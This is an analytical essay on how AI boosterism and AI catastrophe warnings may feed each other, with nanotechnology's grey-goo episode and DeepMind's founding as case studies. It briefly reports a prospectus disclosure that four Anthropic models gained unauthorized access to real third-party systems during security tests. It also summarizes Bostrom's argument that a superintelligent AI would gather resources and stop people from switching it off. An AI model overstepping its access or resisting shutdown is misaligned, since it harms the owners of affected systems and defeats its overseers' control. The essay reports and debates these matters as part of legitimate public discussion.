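# How AI hype and AI risk warnings reinforce each other in public debate

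## The claim that hype and warnings feed each other

In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), companies, investors and enthusiasts say that the technology is, or will soon be, immensely powerful. Researchers, campaigners and some of the same companies warn that it could kill people on a vast scale or permanently escape human control. Some critics argue that each side helps the other gain credibility, funding and attention. Others respond that the warnings are sincere and older than the companies, and that many people with nothing to sell share them.

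In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares and listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risks. The risk factors ran to more than 90 pages, about a third of the filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Every company that goes public has to list its risks, but Mills called Anthropic the first in modern history to go to such extremes. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of the shares in November, and the stock closed its first day of trading 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews's *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour found such warnings a strange way for an industry to seek publicity, but concluded that they amounted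 to publicity.

### Hype, warnings and criti-hype

Scholars define hype either by its lack of evidence or by its effects. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes exaggerated talk that persuades people that a technological change is desirable and inevitable, and that the chance to take part is closing fast. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adds that the articles, keynotes and viral posts that seem to report excitement also produce it. A workable definition must cover both evidence and effects, so hype consists of claims about a technology's powers or prospects that go beyond the evidence and draw attention, money or support.

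Under this definition, whether a claim is hype is settled when it is made. Thais cites Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who in 2015 called self-driving "almost" a solved problem. Driverless cars did later reach some city streets, but his statement still counts as hype.

Capability boosterism is promotion that stresses how powerful AI is or soon will be. A catastrophic-risk warning is a public statement that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Either is hype only where it goes beyond the evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found both critics and proponents using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues also distinguish two routes to disaster that the word "doom" conflates. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance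 in making a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Seymour quotes the definition in Jacobin as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism feeds on hype because without the inflated claim, the critic would have much less to be alarmed about. It feeds hype because the critic repeats the claim to people who would have distrusted it in an advertisement.

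Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* (2022), by the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow, describes how this happens with social media. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium, which they justify by claiming that their machine learning can steer what people do. Doctorow thinks the evidence for this is thin, and points out that Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. When former president Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for radicalizing people in a speech at Stanford, he gave advertisers a reason to believe the companies' claim. Doctorow accepts that the companies can do harm. In his account, their surveillance helps advertisers and extremists find receptive people, but this falls well short of mind control. A year earlier, in Pluralistic's *Criti-Hype* (2021), he had applied the term to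 AI scientists who overstate what their technology can do by confessing, with apparent remorse, that they are about to put millions of people out of work.

Criti-hype can also distort regulation. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) considers systems sold for tasks they cannot do, such as assessing people's emotions. A law based on the premise that an emotion detector works supports the manufacturer's claims and may speed the detector's use where the law does not apply. Critics can benefit from criti-hype too. The education researcher Neil Selwyn, writing about a 2024 essay by Vinsel in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, notes that academics who chase the newest technology collect citations, book contracts and grants, while familiar software goes on making people miserable. Selwyn's own field produced many articles against online exam proctoring during the pandemic, although most universities never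 adopted it.

Vinsel's term applies only when the claims that the critic repeats are inflated. If Facebook's advertising had worked as its salespeople said, Obama would have been making an ordinary criticism. A writer who applies the term to warnings about AI has therefore already taken a position on how powerful AI will be. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast that took Vinsel's essay as its starting point, applied it in this way.

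### Six claims

Critics often make several charges in one breath. There are six, and someone can accept one and reject the next.

The mildest version is the shared-assumption claim, which says that boosters and warners hold the same belief about AI's power. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote the book *The AI Con*, argued on KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that boosters and "doomers" are two sides of one coin. The podcast Voices of VR describes the shared belief as the view that AI is all-powerful and completely inevitable. Inevitability fits many warners badly, because anyone who calls for a halt to AI development, as the signatories of a well-known open letter did in March 2023, must think that people can still choose. The belief that AI is all-powerful fits them better, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that the biological-weapons route doesn't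 need an all-powerful machine.

Boosters and warners are not at fault for sharing a belief if it is true. Seymour argues in Jacobin that it is false. He says that a language model is a fixed mathematical function, and that its "goals" are a researcher's shorthand for regular outputs, which the warners then mistake for causes inside the machine. This objection would matter more if the danger depended on whether the model really has goals, but an output that shuts down a hospital does the same damage either way. The blog post *"The AI Con" Con* argues that Bender and Hanna's account of what AI can do would have fit the systems of 2020 and has not been updated since. Boosters and warners may agree simply because both have kept up with the evidence.

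According to the attention claim, warnings bring AI products publicity, and publicity for the products brings the warnings an audience. Marx (2026) asserts the first half in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saying that stories of rogue AI agents generate press. Swoboda and colleagues defend something like the second half. They suggest that ChatGPT drew interest and money to generative AI, and that the rapid development then made more people worry. If the second half explains most of what happened, warnings seem to be more a result of publicity than a source of it.

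Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the reasoning for the claim that warnings raise what investors and customers will pay. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that AI companies need enormous sums, so they must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end history. He adds that a machine that can wipe out civilization can surely answer some emails. The step from danger to usefulness is weak, because plenty of dangerous things are worthless. Investors also have to fear lawsuits, bans and the catastrophe itself. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated extinction as a problem for the lawyers drafting the share offerings. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI nearly octupled from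 2022, to $25.2 billion, but say there is no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle the matter either, because every buyer had the same prospectus and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the warning.

According to the authority claim, warnings make the companies that issue them look like the only competent guardians, which tilts regulation in their favor. At the extreme, this leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation, often to keep competitors out. This happens when officials accept that the danger is real and technical, then turn for advice to the people who know the technology best, who are the people building it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of reducing existential risk presents private companies and investors as the rightful stewards of humanity's future. *The Compulsory Imaginary*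 (2026) finds a subtler version in a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits. On this reading, disowning the propaganda gave him the standing to describe a grand future of his own. The reading is clever but risky, because if both boasting and declining to boast count as hype, nothing an executive does could count against the charge.

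The distraction claim is that talk of catastrophe draws concern away from the harm AI does now. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that follows automated decision-making in Europe, makes this claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) by comparing AI companies with cigarette makers. In Kayser-Bril's account, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the findings about smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a 2026 trial about addictive design that the evidence against the companies was too weak. Kayser-Bril says AI companies instead flood the discussion with possible future harm and leave the evidence of present harm alone. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes,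 and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium that none of them observed. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of extinction and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

Kayser-Bril can point to a meeting and a decision in the tobacco case, but relies on inference from a sequence of events for AI, and concedes that executives more likely noticed that a story worked than met in secret. The events could also have other explanations, such as ordinary lobbying. Swoboda and colleagues make the same contrast with tobacco but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that industries that fear regulation usually play down risks, so a company that plays them up may bring more regulation on itself. They add that in 2024 California's governor signed several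 bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This suggests that lawmakers were not wholly diverted from present harms, though those harms might otherwise have received even more attention. Both sides have a stake in the debate. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the moratorium letter.

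The last claim is that people stop believing safety arguments because warnings resemble marketing or rest on forecasts whose dates get pushed back. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Thais writes that misleading claims also affect how the wider public judges the field's validity. Repeating the warnings may hurt credibility too. Serazio opens with alarms about a rogue model and a call for a halt, then reveals that they date from 2023. Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger of extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed, and a reader who dismisses the danger because of that sentence is reacting as the credibility claim predicts.

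Each of the six needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | Boosters and warners forecast similar powers at similar dates | Leading warnings depend on much weaker systems than boosters promise |
| Attention | Interest in a product jumps after a warning, with no launch nearby; warnings find a larger audience after a launch | Warnings leave interest in products flat, and launches leave the audience for warnings flat |
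| Investment | Investors or customers who hear a warning offer more than similar ones who do not | They offer the same or less |
| Authority | Officials give the warning firms a say that outsiders lack, or write rules that only those firms can meet | Warnings lead to rules that bind the warning firms hardest, over their objections |
| Distraction | Coverage, funding or lawmaking on present harms falls as talk of catastrophe grows | Work on present harms holds up or grows alongside it |
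| Credibility | People who learn of a sales motive, or see a forecast fail, trust later safety arguments less | Their trust holds steady |

The claims can also conflict. A warning has to convince somebody if it is to raise a share price or win influence with regulators, but according to the credibility claim, people are ceasing to be convinced. Both can be true of different audiences, such as investors and newspaper readers, or of the same audience in different years. A critic who asserts both of the same people at the same time needs to explain how both can hold. The table does not explain why statements about the future change what people do in the present. The sociology of expectations studies that question and has older cases than AI to draw on.

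### Effect, motive and truth

Most of the six claims concern the effects of warnings, but much of the public argument is about the motives of the people who issue them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists possible motives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Large companies can use fear to place regulatory burdens on competitors, including those who give their models away. Entrepreneurs can use it to interest investors. Fear is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company or a legislator pose as a savior. Some people hope to sell compliance services for the resulting rules. Ng adds that someone can also escalate without scheming, by receiving praise for a mild remark about danger, making a stronger one, and then feeling bound to stay consistent.

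Ng qualifies his list of incentives by writing that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI. His caution about motives is sensible, because a list of incentives shows that a person could gain from a warning but not whether that gain motivated them.

A warning can therefore work as promotion even if no one intends it to. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the fear of extinction was not a marketing stunt, Serazio replied that it could be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intended the advertising. Seymour considers the fear a fantasy but does not doubt that Coxon sincerely holds it. The investment claim can be true even if the warner is sincere, so a rising share price does not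 show whether the warner is honest. To show motive, a critic needs other evidence, such as internal messages or a pattern of warning only when it is profitable.

A warning that promotes a product may still be true. Fire alarm companies profit from fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger. The speaker's motive does affect how much listeners should change their minds on the speaker's word alone, and the size of that effect can be calculated.

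Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 AI firms have a dangerous product. A listener who knows nothing else would give any one firm a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of the dangerous firms issue a warning, as do 30% of the safe ones, from excess caution or error. Then 90 dangerous firms and 270 safe ones warn. Since 90 of the 360 firms that warn are dangerous, a firm's warning raises the listener's estimate for that firm from 10% to 25%.

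If warnings help sales, and 60% of the safe firms therefore issue them, the 90 dangerous firms that warn are joined by 540 safe ones, and a warning raises the estimate only to about 14%. The products are as dangerous as before, but a warning is now weaker evidence of which ones are dangerous. Even if safe firms warned as often as dangerous ones, a warning would leave the estimate at its original 10% rather than lower it to zero. A sales motive can remove a warning's value as evidence, but showing that the danger is unlikely takes a further argument.

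The estimate changes again when speakers have to give up a job or a large block of shares to warn. Suppose such people speak up in only 50% of dangerous cases and 2% of safe ones. That makes 50 warnings from the dangerous side and 18 from the safe side, and the estimate rises to about 74%. How much a warning raises the estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 3 to 1 for the ordinary firm, 1.5 to 1 for the firm with something to sell, and 25 to 1 for the person who makes the sacrifice. But silence becomes less reassuring when warning requires such a sacrifice, since half of the people who know of a danger keep quiet.

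Much of the disagreement between Kayser-Bril and Swoboda is about the second rate, how often a company with a safe product would warn anyway. The incentives Ng describes suggest that it would do so often, while the record of industries that hid their risks suggests that it seldom would. The rate is probably high in a prospectus, because the law requires a company to list what might go wrong, so the sentence about humanity is weak evidence of danger. Some of the surrounding material is more informative. Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during security tests. The owners of those systems can confirm or deny this, whatever the company hoped to gain by publishing it.

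## How expectations shape a technology: the case of nanotechnology

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future guide what people fund, build and regulate now. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied the subject together since 2002, names stem cells and nanotechnology as fields that often rely heavily on visionary claims. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a meter. It is a useful comparison for AI because one author, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, gave the public both the field's grandest promise and its most famous disaster scenario. Enough time has also passed to see what became of each.

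### Predictions that alter what they predict

The oldest idea in the field comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), which describes a hypothetical sound bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors. Some believe the rumor and withdraw their money, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails because no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumor can now say they were right. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that are false at the start and come true because people act on them.

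In a footnote he named the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so that it does not come true. Many warnings are meant to do this. Someone who predicts a flood to get a town to build a dike hopes to be wrong, and if the town stays dry, it can be hard to tell whether the warning was unfounded or helped prevent the flood.

Merton, whose main subject was racial discrimination, also showed how to test such a claim. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left thousands of Black workers with few job offers except from employers facing a strike, and the unionists then cited the strikebreaking as proof. Merton argued that exclusion was the cause, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions admitted Black workers. Anyone who claims that hype caused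 something needs a similar comparison with a place or time in which people did not hold the belief.

Merton limited the self-fulfilling prophecy to human affairs, since a prediction about Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Expectations can only partly determine how a technology turns out. They can bring it money, staff and favorable laws, but they cannot make a chemical reaction work.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, studied a case closer to the bank example, the theory of options, which are contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. In 1973 economists published a formula for pricing them. Prices on the new options exchange in Chicago often differed from the formula at first. Traders then began to carry sheets of the formula's prices, buying options that looked cheap by comparison and selling those that looked expensive,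 which pushed prices toward the formula. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices again matched the formula less closely.

A performative statement is a statement about the future that helps to bring about, or to prevent, what it describes. MacKenzie's test for performativity, as the philosopher Uskali Mäki quotes it, is whether using a model in practice moves prices closer to the model. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* is named for the opposite effect, in which using a model moves prices further from it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats one of MacKenzie's categories as Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy under a new name, though a formula, unlike Merton's rumor, need not start out false.

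The idea can be stated so broadly that it means nothing. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, pointed out that a market consists of what people do, so in a weak sense people's ideas always help to make it. At the other extreme is what MacKenzie called the "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. The interesting cases lie in between, and for a technology the question is how much of the result depended on belief and how much on the material.

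### From promise to requirement

In *Promising technology*, Harro van Lente (1993), a Dutch scholar of innovation, explained how belief gets a technology built. He followed a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. His central finding was that promises turn into requirements. Researchers say that a technology could do something valuable. Managers or officials accept this and set money aside, which protects the work before it produces much. Other firms and governments see the funding and start their own programs for fear of falling behind. The researchers must now deliver results they had only said were possible, and a government that stays out has to explain why.

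*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) brought this work together. It treats expectations as pictures of future capabilities that circulate in the present, attracting investment, justifying decisions and coordinating people who otherwise have little in common. A chemist, a minister and an investor can all support "nanotechnology" while imagining different things, because the term is vague. But Selin (2006) found that people in nanotechnology had trouble understanding one another because they defined the field by their own conflicting expectations, including about how soon it would produce results.

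Public funding for nanotechnology followed van Lente's sequence closely. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at the California Institute of Technology. He spoke of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and of finding tumors when they were only a few cells across. He said some of the goals might take 20 years or more, and gave this as a reason for the government to pay. Japan, the European Union, China and many others started or expanded programs. In December 2003 the US Congress wrote the initiative into law and authorized about $3.7 billion over four years.

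The promise of nanotechnology helped create part of what it described. The funding it attracted produced laboratories, journals, trained people and many useful materials, but not the machine that had first made nanotechnology famous.

### Grey goo

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described an "assembler", a machine that would build things by guiding molecules into place, much as ribosomes in living cells build proteins, but from a far wider range of materials. It could also build copies of itself. In Drexler's example, each assembler takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, so the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours and one becomes about 69 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, except that they would run out of raw material long before then. Drexler gave this example in a chapter on abundance, because machines that copy themselves would make manufactured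 goods extremely cheap.

In a later chapter, Drexler described how the same technology could lead to disaster. Tough, omnivorous replicators could escape, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. He reported that people who followed the subject called this the "gray goo problem". The claim that hype and warnings share an assumption is true here, because both the abundance and the disaster depend on exponential copying. A chemist who showed that assemblers could not work would have ruled out both. Drexler thought that somebody would build assemblers sooner or later, so instead of concluding that research should stop, he thought that cooperating democracies should build them first and prepare defenses.

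The alarm reached a much larger public in April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would give individuals the means of mass destruction, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* featured a swarm of predatory nanomachines, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo, a term he later said he had never used.

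The most prominent reply came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Writing in *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that neither his designs nor the ribosome used such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals, so a machine modeled on them would be limited in what it could build. Drexler said that he had never proposed using enzymes and that rigid machinery would bring reactive molecules together. Smalley closed by accusing Drexler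 and the people around him of scaring children.

Neither man settled the technical question. Drexler had shown that nature builds things molecule by molecule, but not that rigid machines can do it with other materials. Smalley had refuted a design that used fingers, but Drexler denied that the design was his. Both also had something at stake. Drexler had founded an institute to prepare the world for assemblers, while Smalley had campaigned for the federal initiative and helped to start a company that made carbon nanotubes.

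Officials, meanwhile, were distancing the field from Drexler. The House of Representatives had voted for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", his term, was feasible. The final act of 2003 instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a phrase that covers ordinary chemistry. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to report on the whole field. Their report, published in July 2004, dealt with grey goo in an annex. They had found no peer-reviewed evidence that self-replicating machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in building them. They took tiny manufactured particles much more seriously, because companies were already making them and nobody knew enough about their effects in the lungs or soil. They advised laboratories and factories to treat these particles as hazardous until someone showed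 otherwise.

Drexler himself had revised the story a month earlier. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming, self-copying machines, because a factory fixed in place could do the work. They said nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident, though someone might still do it on purpose. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The revised account kept the technology's promised benefits but removed most of the danger, so the two were easier to separate than the book had suggested.

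### Why nanotechnology's promoters did not sell with doom

Predictions of doom do not always help a field raise money. Millions of people had heard that nanotechnology could end the world, and the people raising money for it spent years trying to get rid of that story. The Dutch scholar Arie Rip noticed that they called the field a revolution when they discussed its benefits but a modest extension of chemistry when they discussed its risks. He also noticed how much the scientists feared the public's fear of nanotechnology, and called this "nanophobia-phobia".

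Nanotechnology's supporters had several reasons to distance themselves from warnings that self-replicating machines might consume the biosphere. European consumers had recently rejected genetically modified food, and in 2003 the campaigning organization ETC Group was demanding a moratorium on new nanomaterials. Most of the money came from governments, which could also ban the technology. The products were sunscreens, coatings and stronger plastics, and the warnings did not make people more eager to buy them. Most funded scientists were not trying to build self-replicating machines, so the warnings did not make them look more skilled.

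Warnings of doom can therefore harm a field more than they help it, and critics who say that such warnings sell a technology need to specify who is buying. The warnings seem more likely to help when the company issuing them is building the technology, when buyers want the power that the danger implies, and when a ban seems unlikely. These conditions are inferred from a single case, and some of the evidence in that case is mixed. Grey goo made the obscure word "nanotechnology" familiar, and some of the excitement that Drexler created probably helped the scientists who later disowned him. Nobody can measure how much it helped, because we don't know how the field would have developed in the 1990s without his book.

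The episode is also weak evidence against the distraction claim. Publicity about an imaginary hazard was part of the background to the British inquiry, which still produced advice about a real one. That advice might have come sooner, though, if newspapers had covered the risk to lungs from the start.

### Who doubts and who believes

Smalley's part in the affair seems to fit another of MacKenzie's ideas, the certainty trough. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explain that MacKenzie's curve plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the work on it. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have watched experiments fail and know how much is still guesswork. It drops among people who use the results without seeing how they were produced. This is the trough, where managers, investors and officials tend to be. Uncertainty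 rises again among outsiders who object to the technology or are committed to a rival one. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to think that confidence in a technology rises steadily with knowledge of it.

Brown and Michael tested the idea on xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. Their interviews mostly supported it, though the same scientist could be doubtful as a researcher in the laboratory and confident as an entrepreneur in front of investors, without feeling any contradiction. Entrepreneurs have an incentive to sound confident because they gain as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and public bodies are usually the ones harmed when the promise later fails.

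People who work closely with a technology do not always judge it well either. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers and found that they were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer and who as a user. The same is true in nanotechnology. Smalley worked with molecules every day and doubted the assembler, as the curve would predict. But Drexler had spent more time than almost anyone on the design of assemblers and was the most confident person in the argument. One can make the curve fit by calling Drexler a user of other people's chemistry, or by calling Smalley the champion of a rival technology, but if people can be reclassified to fit the curve, it cannot help us decide which of them to believe.

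### The "if and then" objection

Grey goo also led philosophers to ask how much time they should spend on machines that nobody had built. Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of technology, addressed the question in 2007, and *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) summarizes his argument. An ethicist begins with an "if", such as that devices linking brains to computers might become common, and moves at once to a "then", such as what this would do to human nature, by which point "might" has become "will". The ethicist has skipped the question of whether anyone can build the device, and has assumed that engineers can make whatever the laws of nature permit. The discussion also takes attention from existing problems. Worst of all, in Nordmann's view, it turns a developer's sales talk into something that everyone expects. Nordmann was describing something close to criti-hype,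 a word Vinsel coined 14 years later.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine can be built, and a 20% chance that it gets out of control if it is. The chance of disaster is then 10% of 20%, or 2%. A writer can make the danger seem ten times larger, without saying anything false, by assuming the machine can be built and debating only the 20%.

The usual reply is that precaution has to start before harm is certain. Lucivero and colleagues note that people prefer to assess a technology while it can still be changed, even though they know least about it then. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology. A 2% chance of a very large harm can also justify considerable effort. The philosopher Armin Grunwald added that Nordmann and his co-author Rip, who had made a similar case together, were confusing the exploration of what a technology might mean with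 practical advice. He considered such exploration a legitimate part of philosophy, but he agreed that the field needed better ways to tell plausible futures from mere speculation.

Both sides can be right if stronger precautions require stronger evidence that the technology in question is possible. The Royal Society's precautionary advice on particles dealt with materials already in production. Joy wanted whole lines of research abandoned because of machines whose feasibility the best-informed people disputed. A cheap step, such as funding a feasibility study, needs much less evidence than abandoning research, so Congress's decision to change the subject of its study looks like a missed chance.

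Lucivero and colleagues suggest how to examine promises about a new technology. Such a promise usually contains three claims that need separate scrutiny: that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that the result will be good. To examine the first claim, they would ask who is making it, to what audience, and what the speaker stands to gain. They would then look at journals and laboratories, where researchers have to convince their peers. Their standard is plausibility, meaning what a particular audience finds credible at a particular time. This standard is practical because nobody can check a forecast in advance, but audiences have often believed false claims and sometimes dismissed true ones.

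### "Deep hype" and artificial general intelligence

Belsunces Gonçalves applied this body of theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. "Deep hype" is built on promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Hardly anyone can check such promises in the present, so the excitement lasts long enough to keep drawing investment, whereas ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four are about AGI itself: what the term means, what the technology would be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics.

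Uncertainty about a technology leaves room for stories about its future. Belsunces Gonçalves calls these stories "sociotechnical fictions", which people do not recognize as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. The process feeds itself, because the stories attract money and the money makes them seem more credible. In this account, warnings of extinction are part of the same process. They act as "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for imagined threats that overshadow urgent present ones.

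Much of this describes something real. A company that calls AGI imminent when it wants investment and distant when a regulator asks questions gains from the vagueness, and van Lente would recognize how a promise has become a race between states. The account of how warnings add to the hype is weaker. The paper dates the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, to six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. It also credits the two with setting off a wave of alarmed coverage. The theory doesn't explain why predictions of doom would feed the hype around AGI when they were such a burden to nanotechnology's promoters.

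The concept of deep hype may not help a critic tell an inflated expectation from a correct one. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. He did not know which element would sustain it, when anyone would achieve it or whether it would yield power stations or bombs, but he expected it to change the world. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed talk of power from atoms as moonshine. Nearly all nine uncertainties were present, along with large promises and fears of catastrophe. A critic in 1934 would have had good grounds for calling the chain reaction deep hype, but a reactor was running in Chicago nine years after Szilard had the idea. The same label would have fit Drexler's assemblers, which nobody has built in the 40 years since his book.

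The concept leads to the same judgment of both because its definition includes the word "overpromissory". To know that someone is promising too much, one must already know what the technology will do. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes this knowledge, writing that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but reports elsewhere that researchers disagree about whether it is feasible. AI progress since 2025 has made the assumption harder to defend. Brown and Michael warned of similar circular reasoning in 2003, when they saw people judge a technology's maturity by the optimism around it and then use that judgment to assess the optimism.

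The concept can pick out statements that nobody could ever check. The forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves collects include one from 2011 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Another is from 2024 by Dario Amodei, who said it could come as early as 2026 or much later. Legg's forecast has a date and a probability, so people can score it alongside similar forecasts, provided they first agree on what would count as AGI. Amodei's is compatible with almost any outcome, though that does not make it false.

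## How warnings about AI led to new AI companies, 2010–2021

Drexler expected somebody to build assemblers sooner or later, so he wanted responsible democracies to build them first. Between 2010 and 2021, people who feared AI reasoned in much the same way, and they founded or financed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that now lead the field. If these companies exist because of that fear, the warnings both publicized AI and helped to create the technology these people feared.

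### DeepMind's first investors

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to build AGI with two colleagues, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors cared about AI then, but the three men found one through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with money from the technology investor Peter Thiel, according to LittleSis, a website that tracks ties between powerful people. Legg took Hassabis to the conference, where Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, according to a Substack *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about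 $2.25 million at the time.

Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that he stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. Gizmodo reported that he later told an audience this century's Antichrist would be someone like Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave DeepMind an introduction and a gathering where people took AGI seriously when most AI researchers did not.

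Fear influenced Elon Musk more directly. Around 2012, Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. This story fits the investment claim better than most of the other evidence does, but it is one anecdote about one unusual investor.

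DeepMind's founders believed that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks of AI, according to Metz and colleagues. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. When the founders sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. The conditions did not give outsiders lasting control. Mallaby's book describes how every such experiment in governance failed, including OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to a review in The Wire.

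### A safer rival to Google

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the case for alarm to a much wider readership with his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He also argued that the first such machine might gain a lead nobody could overcome, so it mattered greatly who built it first. Bostrom warned that a race would tempt competitors to skimp on safety, and he favored collaboration.

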